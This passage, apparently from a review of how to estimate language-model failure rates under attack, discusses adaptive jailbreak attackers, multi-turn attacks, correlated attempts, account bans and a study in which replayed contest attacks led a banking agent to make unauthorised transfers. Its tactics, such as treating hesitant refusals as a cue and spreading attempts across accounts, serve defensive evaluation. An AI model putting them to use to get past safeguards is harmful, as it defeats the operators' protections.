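Attackers are harder to deal with because they choose the prompts. Suppose an attacker has ten ways of making a request, one with a failure probability of 5% and nine with 0.01%. The average is about 0.5%, so an attacker who picks at random each time has a 40% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. An attacker who already knows the best method has a 99.4% chance. One who doesn't know it at first can raise their chance from 40% towards 99.4% by learning from the replies. For example, a hesitant refusal may be a sign that a line of questioning is worth pursuing. *MT-JailBench*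 (2026) describes how success in a conversation depends on a series of such decisions, including when to retry, change direction or stop.

In Vega and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the best random edits succeeded on 33% of requests and an adaptive attacker succeeded on 97%, with almost the same number of attempts. No weighting of the random edits would have predicted the 97%, because the adaptive attacker used prompts that the random edits couldn't produce.

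Attackers can also choose which model writes their queries. Jones and colleagues considered a choice between two models, where the more capable one costs at least ten times as much. Forecasts from small samples identified the better use of the budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options' highest failure probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. However, these forecasts don't account for attackers who adjust their queries to the model they are attacking.

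An evaluator can still measure the failure rate against a specified attacker with a specified budget. This rate is a valid frequency, but it gives only an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs. If a known prompt works with probability p, an attacker who can repeat it needs at most 1/p attempts on average, but might at any time find a better prompt that needs fewer.

### When attempts are linked

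The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ requires independent attempts. Broadwater also lists independence as an assumption behind the expected number of failures, but that number is np whether or not the attempts are independent, as long as p is the correct average. Suppose a server fault makes 1,000 queries in a row fail, and each block of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit. The expected number of failures in a million queries is still one, but the chance of at least one failure is only 0.1%, and failures come 1,000 at a time. A company would need to prepare for this very differently than for independent failures with the same average.

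Turns in one conversation are linked because the model reads the earlier turns before each reply. Let hₜ be the chance of failure at turn t if there has been none so far. The chance of a failure within T turns is

1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T).

If a model's chances of failing on four successive turns, given no earlier failure, are 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the chance that it fails at least once is about 25%. Four independent attempts at the first turn would give only 0.4%. The chance of failure can also fall during a conversation if a model that has refused once becomes more likely to refuse again. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, therefore separates the number of independent conversations from the number of turns allowed in each.

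In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) measured the effect of earlier messages in a simulated bank where an AI agent could transfer money. Uchibeke tested 14 models by replaying attacks that contestants had written in a public competition. A failure was a transfer to a recipient the rules didn't allow, so identifying one didn't require a judge. For one type of attack, the final message alone caused one failure in 2,184 runs, while the full sequence of messages caused 112 in 2,183. For most other types, the earlier messages made little difference. Replaying fixed messages removes part of the danger, because contestants had written them in response to a different agent and couldn't adjust them to each new model.

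Of 76,842 runs, 140 failed. These failures came from 24 of the 790 sessions in which contestants had written the attacks, and 67 came from a single session. With an automatic check on payments, none of 69,297 runs failed. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% upper limit of 0.0043% per run. Counting sessions instead gives a limit of 3/790, or 0.38%, which is almost 90 times as high. The second limit applies to the risk that a new contestant's session contains an attack that works. Uchibeke's company makes the payment check, but the statistical point doesn't depend on how good the product is.

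Links between answers also reduce how much a test can show. If answers come in groups of m, and c is the correlation between two answers in the same group, then n answers are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, 2,000 answers are worth about 690. Zhao lists many possible sources of such links, including shared users, stored answers, retrieved documents and the routing of requests between servers. APST's 9,000 answers per model came from 90 prompts. If each prompt either always fails or never does, which is plausible at temperature zero, they say no more about the average over similar prompts than 90 answers would. Gemma's 19.5% would then have a margin of about 8 percentage points instead of 0.8.

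Accounts create another link, because a service may block someone before the attempts run out. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, a figure that covers violations of all its policies and not just repeated attacks. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt gets the account blocked with probability b. The chance of success before a block is

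p / (p + (1 − p)b).

With p = 1% and b = 5%, an attacker with one account has a 17% chance of succeeding before being blocked, even though unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 84% if the service doesn't link them. The failure probability p is still useful here, but the attacker's chance of success depends just as much on how quickly the service blocks accounts and how easily the attacker can open new ones.

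### When is a probability too small to matter?

The tree search described earlier proved that some failures are possible, but could show only that their probability was at least 10⁻¹⁴ or even 10⁻³⁴. Whether a tiny failure probability p per query matters depends on how p compares with 1/k, where k is the number of attempts anyone could make. If p is far below 1/k, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is about kp. The chance is about 63% if p equals 1/k and about 95% if p equals 3/k.

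The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 in the table above means one failure in 200 billion answers. Someone who sent that exact wording a million times would have about a one in 200,000 chance of seeing a failure. For that wording, the probability is practically zero, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

The worst rewording of the same request had a failure probability of 0.15%, so at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed with probability 78%. An evaluator can therefore dismiss a wording with a tiny p, but not the request behind it. The relevant number of queries, k, also depends on the setting. A failure probability of 10⁻⁸ is negligible against an attacker who may have only a few hundred attempts, but a large service that may answer billions of queries would expect ten failures per billion.

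Comparing p with 1/k shows whether to expect a failure, but how small a chance of failure is acceptable depends on the harm it would cause. To keep the chance of any failure in k attempts below 5%, p has to be below about 0.05/k. Plain sampling needs about 60 × k answers without a failure to show this, or 60 million when k is a million. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the acceptable chance may be far below 5%, and the number of answers needed grows in inverse proportion to that chance.

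### Which decisions can rest on it?

A failure probability per query is enough when failures are accidental, the number of queries is known and the test prompts resemble real use. An operator can use it to estimate how many complaints to expect, to decide whether a cheaper model is good enough, or to set a limit for accepting a new version. In Zhao's example, the operator of a customer-support model that handles billing disputes accepts a version only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. If the conversations are independent and representative, 119 in a row without a serious failure would meet this standard. Using whole conversations as the unit avoids treating the turns within them as independent.

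Zhao argues that the evidence behind such an acceptance decision can become invalid if the model, its system prompt, the filters or the routing change, or if customers start asking for different things.

Forecasts for much larger volumes are less accurate, even without an opponent. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, for up to 500,000 queries from the same source. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That accuracy may be enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to choose between two similar models.

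The per-query average does not measure the risk from a determined attacker. Zhao defines security, which includes protection against adversaries, as a separate property from reliability. An operational profile based on ordinary use is a poor guide to an attacker's queries, because an attacker has every reason to depart from it. A bank can accept a payment agent that makes an accidental error once in a million transactions if the bank can reverse the error. The same average gives no protection if a customer can find the wording that triggers the error and repeat it. The bank then needs to know how much effort the best available attack takes, how soon its monitoring would stop the attacker, and whether a separate check would block the payment if the model fails.
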